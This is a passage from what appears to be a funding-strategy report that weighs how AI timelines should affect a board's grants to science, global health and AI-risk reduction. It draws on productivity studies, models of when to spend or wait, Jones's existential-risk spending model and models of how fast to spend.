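Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. That is half the value Benjamin Jones uses for research. In the last section's two-input example, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the ceiling on output from 2 times its starting level to 1.26 times, however good AI becomes. The software model has several stages instead of two inputs, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but bottlenecks can limit output more than they did in the earlier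 examples.

More software releases don't necessarily lead to more use. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI's benefits may be larger. Developers may also adopt a tool just before starting a busy project, which could make the tool's effect look larger than it is, although the matching and several other checks reduce this problem.

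Published papers are perhaps the closest scientific equivalent of finished software releases, and patients treated the closest equivalent of app use. A funder who measures AI-enabled science by the number of candidate drugs or draft papers would be doing much the same as measuring software by lines of code.

### What counts as a complement, and for how long?

Very few of these studies measure how an input's value changed as AI improved. They mostly show which steps AI can do and which remain slow, so sorting the inputs takes some judgment.

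| Input | Effect of current AI on its value | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and running computer experiments | Substitute | Strong |
| Searching for proofs of well-posed problems | Substitute | Fairly strong, though many proofs still need checking |
| Choosing questions and abandoning bad approaches | Complement | Two papers |
| Checking and explaining results | Complement | Good in mathematics and software |
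| Hands-on laboratory skill | Probably a complement | One trial, with beginners |
| Testing drugs in patients | Complement | Strong on how long trials take, weak on AI's effect |
| Well-organised public data | Complement | One outstanding success |

The third row could change fastest. In early 2025, a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues found that AI coding tools made experienced developers 19% slower. Demirer and colleagues, using data that extend into 2026, find large gains that grew with each generation of tools. The studies used different methods and developers, so better tools may not explain the whole difference, but a board that had planned around the 19% slowdown would have been badly wrong within about a year. Kirgis and colleagues already plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

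The trial durations come from a decade of drug development, and no evidence so far suggests that AI is shortening them much. They could still fall quickly if regulators accepted new kinds of evidence or health systems built better trial networks, but a board would probably see either change coming. It would have less warning if AI learned to choose good research questions. If a grant depends on what AI can't do, the board would be sensible to recheck the evidence every year and release the money in stages, so that it can still act on what it finds.

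## Should research or health spending wait for better AI?

AI tools are improving so quickly that a board might do better to save its research money for a few years. A laboratory that starts in 2030 with much better software could overtake one that started in 2027. Health charities face a similar choice. AI may eventually make treatments and their delivery cheaper, but people die while a charity waits.

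### Leaving later and arriving first

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when a scientist with a fixed budget should delay buying a computer. The speed available at a given price was doubling every 18 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on a 1999 machine would finish 3.25 months sooner if the scientist waited a year and then bought a faster one. For any calculation shorter than 26 months, it was best to start immediately.

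The same reasoning applies to any project that keeps the tools it starts with. If the project would take *T* years at today's speed, and speed grows at a continuous rate *g*, then after a delay of *s* years it finishes at

*s* + *T*e^(−*gs*).

The first term is the wait and the second is the work, which shrinks as tools improve. Waiting brings the finish date forward as long as each extra day of delay shortens the work by more than a day. The best delay is *s* = ln(*gT*)/*g* if *gT* is more than 1. Otherwise the project should start at once. With *T* = 10 and *g* = 0.3 (speed doubles about every 2.3 years), the best delay is 3.7 years. The work then takes 3.3 years, so the project finishes after 7 years instead of 10.

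Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked the same question about starships, since a faster ship that leaves later might arrive first. For a journey of six light years, with growth of about 1.4% a year, he calculated that the best plan was to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145 years, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Kennedy (2013) states the important assumption that a crew's technology stops improving once it leaves.

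Laboratories can install better software in the middle of a project. If a laboratory does this continuously, the ten-year project takes ln(1 + *gT*)/*g*, or 4.6 years, and waiting 3.7 years before starting would delay the finish to year 6. Waiting therefore makes most sense when a project must commit to the tools it starts with, such as a custom-built instrument. A funder can avoid some of these commitments by renting computing instead of buying it, and by letting researchers change their methods without applying for a new grant.

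### When only part of the work speeds up

If six of the ten years are a clinical trial that AI cannot shorten, the best delay with fixed tools is about seven months, which brings the finish forward by only three weeks.

Changing the order of the work can save far more time. Researchers who collect blood samples for six years and then analyse them can do the analysis with tools six times as fast as today's, so four years of analysis takes eight months. Researchers can't reorder a drug trial this way, because somebody has to design the drug before they can test it.

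| Project that would take ten years with today's tools | Finish if it starts at once | Finish if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up all of it; tools fixed at the start | 10 years | 7.0 years, after waiting 3.7 |
| AI speeds up all of it; tools updated throughout | 4.6 years | 6.0 years, after waiting 3.7 |
| Four years that AI speeds up, then a six-year trial; tools fixed at the start | 10 years | 9.9 years, after waiting 0.6 |
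| The same; tools updated throughout | 8.6 years | 8.9 years, after waiting 0.6 |
| Six years of collecting samples, then analysis with the newest tools | 6.7 years | 7.2 years, after waiting 0.6 |

A growth rate of 0.3 is also high for a whole project. If the 30% rise in software releases that Demirer and colleagues found took five years, *g* for finished software is about 0.05, and only a project that would take more than 19 years would gain from waiting.

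Nobody can be sure that past growth will continue, either. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the waiting calculation to computer modelling, points out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If progress stopped on the first day of the 3.7-year wait, the ten-year project would finish in year 13.7. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017), on the other hand, finds that vehicle speeds have historically grown faster than earlier calculations assumed. Faster growth can shorten the best delay, because the tools become good enough sooner. If *g* were 0.6, the best delay for the ten-year project would fall from 3.7 years to 3.0.

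### Finishing sooner or finishing more cheaply

Gottbrath and colleagues held the budget fixed and looked for the earliest finish date, but a funder may care more about cost than speed. If nobody needs the microscope labels from the first section before 2031, waiting until 2030 to produce them saves 4.5 million dollars without delaying anyone's work.

For the malaria study, by contrast, waiting a year could lose far more lives than it saves. If AI could do $4 million worth of the work, at a price that falls by about a quarter each year, waiting would save roughly $1 million, enough to save 200 lives with bednets. But it would also delay a one-in-five chance of saving 20,000 lives a year, losing 4,000 lives on average, unless somebody else would have found the treatment by then. The board should pay for the samples in 2027 and hold back the money for analysing them.

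Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that some work to prepare for AI has to start early even though it is mainly valuable if transformative AI arrives late. Training researchers is a likely example, since a later donor with more money could not buy ten years of experience.

### When the results come after transformative AI

A project that starts promptly can still finish after AI has made its results unnecessary. The share of its value that it keeps is

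P(AI arrives after the results) + *f* × P(AI arrives first),

where *f* is the fraction of the value that survives when AI arrives first. Under the working weights, a project that pays off at the start of 2041 keeps 40% of its value plus *f* times the other 60%. If nothing survives, it has to be 2.5 times as good as a quick project to compete. If half survives, it keeps 70% and has to be only 1.4 times as good.

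The working weights reduce the value of slow projects slightly more than Ord's timelines, under which a five-year book project kept 80% of its value. A book that the board funded at the start of 2027 and that had its effect at the start of 2032 would keep 71.5%, or 86% if half its value survived the arrival of transformative AI. Ord guesses in his Forethought essay that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He mainly means careers, but good grants probably vary at least as much.

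Charity evaluators usually express the same idea as a yearly discount rate. GiveWell once discounted future benefits by 4% a year, of which 1.4 percentage points covered major changes to the world. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed 7% and calculated that this would cut the cost-effectiveness of deworming by 45–46%. The working weights imply about a 6.5% chance of arrival each year until 2040, which would support a rate above 7%. Deworming is especially sensitive to the rate because much of its estimated benefit is extra income that people earn years after treatment. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* similarly argues that people who expect rapid AI-driven growth should be less excited about programmes that raise incomes slowly.

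One reply to the discount-rate essay was that AI could take years to affect the poorest countries much. If the delay were ten years, AI could make a treatment due at the start of 2041 redundant only if it arrived by the end of 2030, so the treatment would keep 75% of its value instead of 40%. But the delay would not preserve that value if AI killed everyone, so *f* depends on what AI does as well as when it arrives.

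### Would AI make other work pointless?

Some people think that *f* is close to zero for nearly everything except AI-risk work, and that other causes are therefore hardly worth funding. They usually expect AI to solve the world's other problems, kill everyone, or change the world so much that today's plans stop making sense.

The hope that AI will solve other problems is most convincing for malaria, since nobody has much reason to use AI to make malaria worse. It is weaker where people disagree about the goal. AI could make laboratory-grown meat cheap, for example, but it could also make factory farms more profitable. Inventing a solution may not be enough. Good HIV drugs existed when the American government cut programmes that delivered them. Even if AI eliminates malaria in 2035, bednets will have saved lives every year until then. The argument for waiting also applies to AI safety research,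 since a well-behaved superintelligence could presumably do it better than people can, yet few people who make the argument conclude that safety research should stop.

The second argument depends on how likely extinction is, and bednets become nearly worthless only if it is close to certain. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10. Suppose, much more pessimistically, that a bednet would give a child 50 more healthy years, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone dies after five. The child still gains five years if that happens, so the bednet keeps 91% of its expected value. It keeps 55% if the chance of extinction is 50%, and 19% if the chance is 90%.

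Great uncertainty doesn't by itself lower a project's value, which weakens the third argument, that funders should save their money until the future is less uncertain. If AI is as likely to double a project's value as to halve it, the expected value rises by a quarter. Closing a programme also means losing its staff and their knowledge, which may be hard to get back.

Predictions of total upheaval have been wrong before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under one government. None of these happened, and conventional armies and ordinary diplomacy still mattered in 2000. One bad prediction about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that an intelligent person can overlook the possibility that much will stay the same.

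A board that waits for AI timelines to become clear may wait too long. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before transformative AI arrives. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he still gave 2038 as his median but would not rule out arrival within nine months. If the board holds money back, it should decide in advance what evidence would make it spend.

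Expecting AI to change everything can lead people to give now rather than save. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) describes a biologist who has pledged to give to charity. If superintelligence goes badly, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, people won't need much help. Both outcomes favour giving to global health now. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead make most human labour worthless, leaving billions of people without work while the owners of capital grew richer. A donor who had saved could then help them. Tristan Cook, another participant, thought that money would more likely stop being useful. Maresca is right that a middle outcome is possible, but saving would help only if private donors could still reach the people in need. That scenario seems too specific to justify saving most of a health budget.

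### Undercut or outweighed

Someone who accepts all these replies could still object that bednets might keep their full value and yet do less good than AI-risk work. AI *undercuts* a project if it lowers the project's value. AI-risk work *outweighs* a project if the same money would do more good if spent on AI risk.

The difference can be large. In the first section's example, the board gave 40 million dollars to AI-risk work and 60 million to health delivery. If AI lowers the return on health delivery by 10%, from 6 units per million dollars to 5.4, the board should move 6 million dollars to AI-risk work. If health delivery keeps its full value but every AI-risk grant does twice as much good as the board thought, the board should move 30 million.

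The critics are right that outweighing could matter more, but they still need evidence about what AI-risk grants achieve, because a very important problem can be hard to affect with money. Even in the example where AI-risk grants are twice as good, $30 million still goes to health delivery because of diminishing returns.

Undercutting matters more when the board chooses between projects in the same field, such as bednets and deworming. AI can also make other projects more valuable. Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons do only a little good while most would-be attackers lack the knowledge to use them. If AI supplied that knowledge, the controls would become much more important. Critics suspect that such cases are rare, and that taking AI into account will seldom make a project that already looked excellent look much better. They may be right, but the board can check by redoing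 the estimate for each of its larger grants.

### Saving lives now or later

Transformative AI could make a bednet redundant only if it arrived within the net's three-year life and reached villages almost at once. Someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation, speaking personally in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, says that AI timelines make no difference to the daily work of distributing nets. The foundation does follow work on vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes.

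A charity that waits cannot bring back the children who die in the meantime, but it still has its money and might save a larger number of other children with it. Suppose the board can save 2,000 lives in 2027 by spending 10 million dollars at 5,000 dollars a life. If it instead invests the money at 5% a year above inflation, it will have 12.2 million dollars at the start of 2031. The working weights give a 25% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then, and the last column of the table assumes that the money saves nobody in that case.

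| Change in the cost of saving a life by 2031 | Cost in 2031 | Lives saved if transformative AI has not arrived | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | 2,431 | 1,823 |
| AI cuts it by a fifth | $4,000 | 3,039 | 2,279 |
| AI cuts it by a fifth, but new donors fund the cheapest programmes first, which doubles it | $8,000 | 1,519 | 1,140 |

Waiting is better than spending in 2027 only in the second row. The last column understates the value of waiting, because people would go on dying of malaria for some time after transformative AI arrived. If the money kept its full value in that case, waiting would also be better in the first row, but still not in the third. The board should therefore think hardest about what other donors will do.

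Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) expects the kind of change described in the third row, because much more money may soon be available for the same programmes. The funder has lowered its standard for health grants and will now pay about $100 for a healthy year of life, up from $50. It also thinks transformative AI could make the world far richer and reduce the need for aid. This favours spending a fixed health budget sooner, but the funder calls it a secondary reason. It admits the expected money may never come.

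The board can spread its spending over more than one year. GiveWell has done this so that it still has money when good opportunities appear, and so that charities know what standard to expect. These are good reasons for a steady budget, but not for stopping net purchases until AI improves.

AI may also affect which health programmes the board chooses. Cleo Nardo imagines a donor who can save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria or give a year's salary to each of five families in Kenya, and who values the two options equally before considering AI. Nardo argues this donor should save the child, because superintelligence would probably make the child's remaining life longer and better. That depends on AI going well. With the earlier 10% chance of extinction within five years, saving the child keeps 91% of its value, while the cash keeps nearly all of its value because families spend it quickly.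 Saving the child is better if the other 90% of futures make the child's life at least about 10% more valuable than the donor first assumed. Someone who expects big medical advances could easily expect a gain that large, though a pessimist could reasonably prefer the cash.

### What would AI change in poorer countries?

A cheaper diagnosis or a new drug does little for a patient who can't reach a clinic. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) examines what holds poorer countries back and how AI might affect it. AI looks most helpful where the problem is a lack of knowledge. For example, neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending, and AI could shorten the search for treatments. Software that reads scans could bring specialists' skills to places without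 specialists.

These benefits still require trained workers, supply chains and working clinics. Earlier technology gives some idea of what to expect. M-Pesa, a mobile money service in East Africa, reduced poverty and helped families through bad years, but the evidence that it made whole economies more productive is much weaker.

AI could leave some countries poorer. Many countries escaped poverty by moving farm workers into factories that made cheap exports, but automation in rich countries could remove the advantage of low wages. AI also threatens jobs in call centres and basic programming, which some economists had hoped would offer another route out of poverty. Governments that already mistreat their citizens could use AI to watch them more cheaply. Rethink Priorities mostly doesn't consider superintelligence, so its conclusions are less useful for the most extreme futures. For less extreme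 futures, they suggest that people will still need health donors' help in 2040.

Funders should pay for AI tools together with the staff and supplies that make them useful, and hold them to the same standard of evidence as other health programmes. A donor who bought a scan-reading tool for a district without the drugs to treat the patients it identified would waste most of the money. There are many tools to choose from. *AI for Health*, by Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues, started its late-2025 review with 258 organisations that were already using AI in healthcare.

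Some of the necessary preparation is slow. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offers 10 to 30 million dollars for work on health and prosperity in a world transformed by AI. It lists clinical trial sites in poorer countries, regulators' capacity to approve treatments, and health data on under-represented populations as investments with long lead times. AI does little to speed up hiring nurses or winning a health ministry's trust, so the board would gain almost nothing by delaying this work. If AI produces good drug candidates in 2032, a trial network that the board began funding in 2027 could be ready to test them.

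## How much should go to reducing risks from AI, and how fast?

AI-risk work can outweigh a good health programme only if the money makes a catastrophe less likely. The best-known estimate of what a country should spend on this is a surprisingly large share of its income. That estimate depends mostly on a guess about what the money would achieve, and part of it seems to come from a units error.

### What is it worth to avoid extinction?

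The economist Charles Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, when they faced a risk of death of about 0.3%, and many AI researchers think the risk from AI is larger. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000).

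That is the value of removing the whole risk. To find out how much to spend, Jones imagines a typical person who earns *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of living on afterwards, and β discounts it for coming later. At the best *x*, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival:

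*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income to spend. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of the person's remaining life, *v*, is measured in years of consumption. It is about 180, because $10 million is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

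For a rough answer, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which he considers cautious, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. In his July 2025 slides, he got the same 1.8% with ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk, which shows how weakly the evidence constrains either number.

Jones's full model replaces the fixed effectiveness of spending with a curve. In the baseline, the risk over the next ten years is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the dangerous period. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

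Those figures come from the March 2025 working paper. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these results.

### A problem with the units

The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's approximation this happens when

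ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline *W* is 0.6. (A remaining life is worth about 120 years of income by the end of the decade, and half of a 1% risk is avoidable.) The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. It would be 0.3, and the optimum zero, if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

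Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, but removing all the avoidable risk is worth only 60% of a year's GDP. Jones's formula appears to use ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year to calculate the cost. A simpler check uses Jones's slides from August 2025, in which spending a year's GDP reduces the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth $25,000 to each person and costs $85,000. Spending less would still cost more than it is worth, because the first dollars on his curve are only about 1.4 times as effective as the average over that whole year's GDP.

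The table gives solutions to the same formula with the cost counted in every year. Jones gives the first four figures in the middle column, and the fifth comes from applying his formula to a 5% risk.

| Change to the baseline | Jones's optimum, % of GDP a year | With the cost counted every year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk, not half | 7.2 | 0 |
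| Future people also count, as many as are alive now | 29.5 | 4.9 |
| The risk is 5% | 32.6 | 8.3 |

With the cost counted this way, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, the share of simulations that give zero spending would rise from a third to more than four-fifths. If the spending lasts a decade, the quick estimate falls from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $55 billion a year for the United States.

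So the size of the risk matters more than Jones's results suggest. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, his case for very large spending still holds after the correction. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari quotes critics of that survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who thought many of the questions were written from the pessimists' point of view. The superforecasters in Clancy's tournament gave much lower estimates, and a board that trusts those estimates should not expect Jones's model to justify spending even 1% of GDP.

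### What would the next dollar do?

A foundation with 100 million dollars needs to know whether its next 10 million would do more good in AI-risk work than in bednets, not what share of American GDP would be ideal to spend on reducing AI risk. For the foundation's decision, the shape of Jones's curve matters even more than the units.

Ten million dollars spent on bed nets saves about 2,000 lives. The world has about 8 billion people, so an AI-risk grant of the same size saves as many lives, on average, if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 4 million. Jones's curve is nearly straight at low levels of spending, so the first billion dollars reduces risk by hardly more than the hundredth billion. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, each doubling of a field's money does the same good, so early money does far more good per dollar than later money. Suppose the AI-risk field will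 otherwise spend 10 billion dollars over the decade, and that under both curves, spending an extra year of American GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones has it.

| Use of the next 10 million dollars | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| AI-risk work, Jones's curve | 9 |
| AI-risk work, logarithmic curve | 2,500 |
| Bednets | 2,000 |

The two curves predict the same effect from spending 31 trillion dollars, but their predictions for 10 million differ almost 300-fold. Nobody has data on spending at either level. The logarithmic curve seems more plausible for a young field, where the best projects are cheap and come first, but its result depends on a guess about the effect of spending trillions of dollars, which no funder will ever test.

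The board would do better to ask what doubling the field would achieve. Assuming logarithmic returns to spending, AI-risk work does as much good per dollar as bednets if doubling its budget for the decade would lower the risk of extinction by 0.017 percentage points, about a sixtieth of a 1% risk. People who think good evaluations and security can change what AI companies do will find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but those who think competition between companies determines the outcome, whatever outside researchers publish, may not. Counting future generations makes the reduction needed smaller, perhaps by a lot.

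Jones's model sets a much lower bar, because its only alternative to safety is consumption. A safety project that saves a life for $5 million passes his test, but it would be a poor choice for a government that could save a life for $1 million through medical research, and a very poor one for a foundation that buys bed nets. On Clancy's scale, the average dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar of consumption by someone on $50,000 a year. All four kinds of spending can easily do more good than consumption, so passing that test is little help in deciding how to divide money among them.

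The comparison with consumption does bear on how large a government's total budget should be. In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future. In his August slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending 100 billion dollars a year, a third of 1% of American GDP. That is about 2,800 dollars per American over ten years, so if a life is valued at 10 million dollars, the spending must lower the risk by at least 0.028 percentage points to be justified. On his baseline curve, it would lower the risk by 0.011 points, which is too little. If the risk were 5%, the reduction would be 0.057 points, about twice what is needed.

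A well-founded willingness to pay doesn't guarantee that there is anything useful to fund. One per cent of American GDP is more than 310 billion dollars a year, about a hundred times a generous guess at what AI-risk work receives. In a 2026 article from his business school, Stanford GSB, Jones says he can't name the right number but is sure it is far above current spending. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, replies that it is less clear what the money would pay for than it was with Covid-19. Most of the proposals he looked at would also change how companies develop AI, so the main sacrifice might be slower progress rather than money. Governments could require much of this by law, and although foundations can't, they can pay people to work out what the law should say.

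### Medical progress and the risk people would accept

AI might also cure diseases, which changes how much danger a selfish person should accept. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that AI will raise economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. If the value of income rises with its logarithm, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If extra income loses its value faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from being richer compared with what they would lose by dying.

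The answer changes again if AI halves the death rate. Even people who care little about extra income should then accept an extinction risk of about 25%, because their lower risk of dying from other causes makes up for it. This reasoning ignores future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct and would gain much less than people alive today from a cure that arrives a few years sooner.

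The medical benefits of AI weaken the case for giving up AI altogether, but not the case for work on reducing its risks. If AI is coming anyway, longer and healthier lives raise *V* in the spending formula, so it is worth spending more to make sure that people survive to enjoy them.

*‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's model written for non-economists, adds growth from sources other than AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk. The same should hold for health, because the more ordinary medical research can lower death rates without advanced AI, the less people need to accept the risks of AI to get the same benefit. This gives the board a modest extra reason to fund broad science, although a foundation's grants are too small to change how much risk society accepts.

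### How quickly should the money go out?

Suppose the board has decided to spend 40 million dollars on AI-risk work, as in the first section's example. It could spend it all in 2027 or spread it over twenty years. Spending early makes the work more likely to help before transformative AI arrives, but saved money earns interest and can go to better-informed projects.

As a first estimate, the share of the remaining money to spend each year equals the chance that transformative AI arrives that year. This is the best plan if that chance is the same every year, each doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of good, and the money is useless for reducing AI risk once transformative AI arrives. The interest rate makes no difference, because higher interest makes saving more rewarding but also makes the fund richer, and the two effects cancel. With the working weights, the chance is about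 6.5% a year, so the board should spend $2.6 million in the first year. Someone who expects a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 should spend about 20%, or $8 million.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a more elaborate model. Donors begin with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know when AI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If they haven't funded enough research by the time AI arrives, everyone dies. If they have, they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

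If the median arrival date for transformative AI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of the money a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% if AI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, the best rate is zero for the first fifty years. Even 5% a year is slow for people who think they have ten years to prevent extinction.

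The main reason is that the model assumes leftover money keeps its value after AI arrives. An earlier version gave it no value, and the best spending rates were much higher, in some cases 100% of the money in a single decade. The 5% ceiling therefore doesn't apply to a donor who expects money to matter little after transformative AI. The model also lets donors turn any sum into research instantly, which makes waiting look safer than it is. In the comments, its author tried replacing money with people, who can either do research or train more researchers. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but train people until then. Since AI has a 50% chance of arriving before the median date, that plan would often produce a large field of researchers who had done no safety research by the time AI arrived.

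Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a third model in 2022, which supports much faster spending. Their funder buys *research*, meaning knowledge of how to make advanced AI safe, and *influence* over the people who build it. Both have steep diminishing returns. Doubling the yearly research budget produces only 23% more research, and doubling the influence budget only 15% more influence. Research and influence together make up preparedness. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so more preparedness helps little at first, then a great deal, and then little again.

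If the median date for transformative AI is 2030, the best spending rate averages about 25% of the money a year if safety is easy and 35% if it is hard. With a median of 2050, it averages about 15% if safety is easy and less than 10% if it is hard. When the problem is hard, a funder with little time has to rush to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with plenty of time can save until it has enough money to get there. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were then spending at most 3% a year.

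Philip Trammell, an economist who has written his own models of when to give, thought their model was broadly on the right track but had errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable. He found, for example, that the value of saving money for a last-minute "fire alarm", when everyone can see that AI is close, depended on whether the model used dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that this error should not affect the main results, because they assumed no spending after the alarm. The error does undermine the finding that an alarm with a reserve to spend would improve the outcome by 36% or more.

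Trammell's other objection, which matters more to a single foundation, is that the model assumes one funder controls all the money. With several funders, each has to consider how the others will respond, which makes this a problem in game theory. Suppose the board spends 10 million dollars early, and a larger donor responds by saving 10 million that it had planned to spend. The field's spending hasn't changed, and the board has only spent its own money before the donor's. Cook thought one funder was a fair approximation because AI-risk donors share a goal. That was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now that thousands of newly rich AI employees are choosing their own charities.

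Saving also risks losing the money before it can be spent. The model assumed that donors' wealth was growing by 20% a year. More than half of the 32 billion dollars it counted for the effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks later. Donors who had planned to spend his money in the 2030s never received it. A spending schedule that relies on the growth of AI companies' shares runs a similar risk.

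Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that early effort is most useful for setting a field's direction and helping it grow, while detailed research is better left until people can see the problem more clearly. Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) for working early, and on risks that might come early, because more people will probably join later and the first work in a small field does the most good.

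Cotton-Barratt's argument still applies, and because so much new money is expected, it supports spending more than the 6.5% from the simple rule. Ord's advice is more out of date. In 2014 safety researchers had no systems like the ones they were worried about. They can now test such systems directly, so detailed research no longer has to wait. Slow field-building, meanwhile, may finish too late. For a board that uses the working weights, spending roughly 10 to 20% of the AI-risk budget each year seems sensible. It should spend faster if the November forecasts persuade it.

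### Does the money also make AI more capable?

A safety grant can backfire if the research also helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The method made chatbots much more useful, and so more profitable.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company during the 18 months in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The company puts 50% of its computing into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the danger at any moment is multiplied by e^(−*S*), so knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later moment. At full speed, the chance of losing control of AI is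 75%, a figure Gan takes from an AI Futures Project example and does not claim to have estimated.

If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received in those 18 months, and the company uses the extra computing for safety early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Taking the computing from capability research instead would reduce the risk more per unit, because it also gives safety researchers more time. But customers would then wait longer for the finished systems and for the computing that is freed when the research ends. Which source reduces risk with less loss to customers depends mainly on how much of that freed computing they could use.

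In the model's baseline, each month of ordinary safety work reduces all later danger by about 8%. If a discovery makes every dangerous capability arrive a month sooner, researchers lose a month of that work, so the discovery leaves the world safer only if it contributes more to safety than the whole field does in a month. Foundations can use this as a rule of thumb, though few grants are likely to have so large an effect in either direction. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing each use's share of computing before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless safety work also speeds up capabilities. It is therefore worth finding out early how much it does.

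Some kinds of AI-risk work are probably much more likely than others to speed up AI development. Methods that make models follow instructions better are the most likely to do so because they have obvious commercial value. Testing whether models could help someone build a weapon does little to make them more capable, although carelessly published test questions could help an attacker. Security work that stops thieves from copying a model may even slow the spread of dangerous systems.

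AI-enabled science can have the same effect. Buying access to AI models adds to developers' income, but a $10 million grant is only about 0.01% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. What the grant produces could matter more. An AI tool that reliably checks published studies would be good for science, but it would also be very close to the automatic reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues noted developers could use to train better AI researchers. The board might still fund the tool, since companies are surely working on something similar, but it should count the spillover against it.

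The robotic laboratory that screens antibiotics raises much less concern of this kind, because its results are about bacteria and drugs and would do little to help anyone build a more general AI.

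## How should a funder hedge between early and late arrival?

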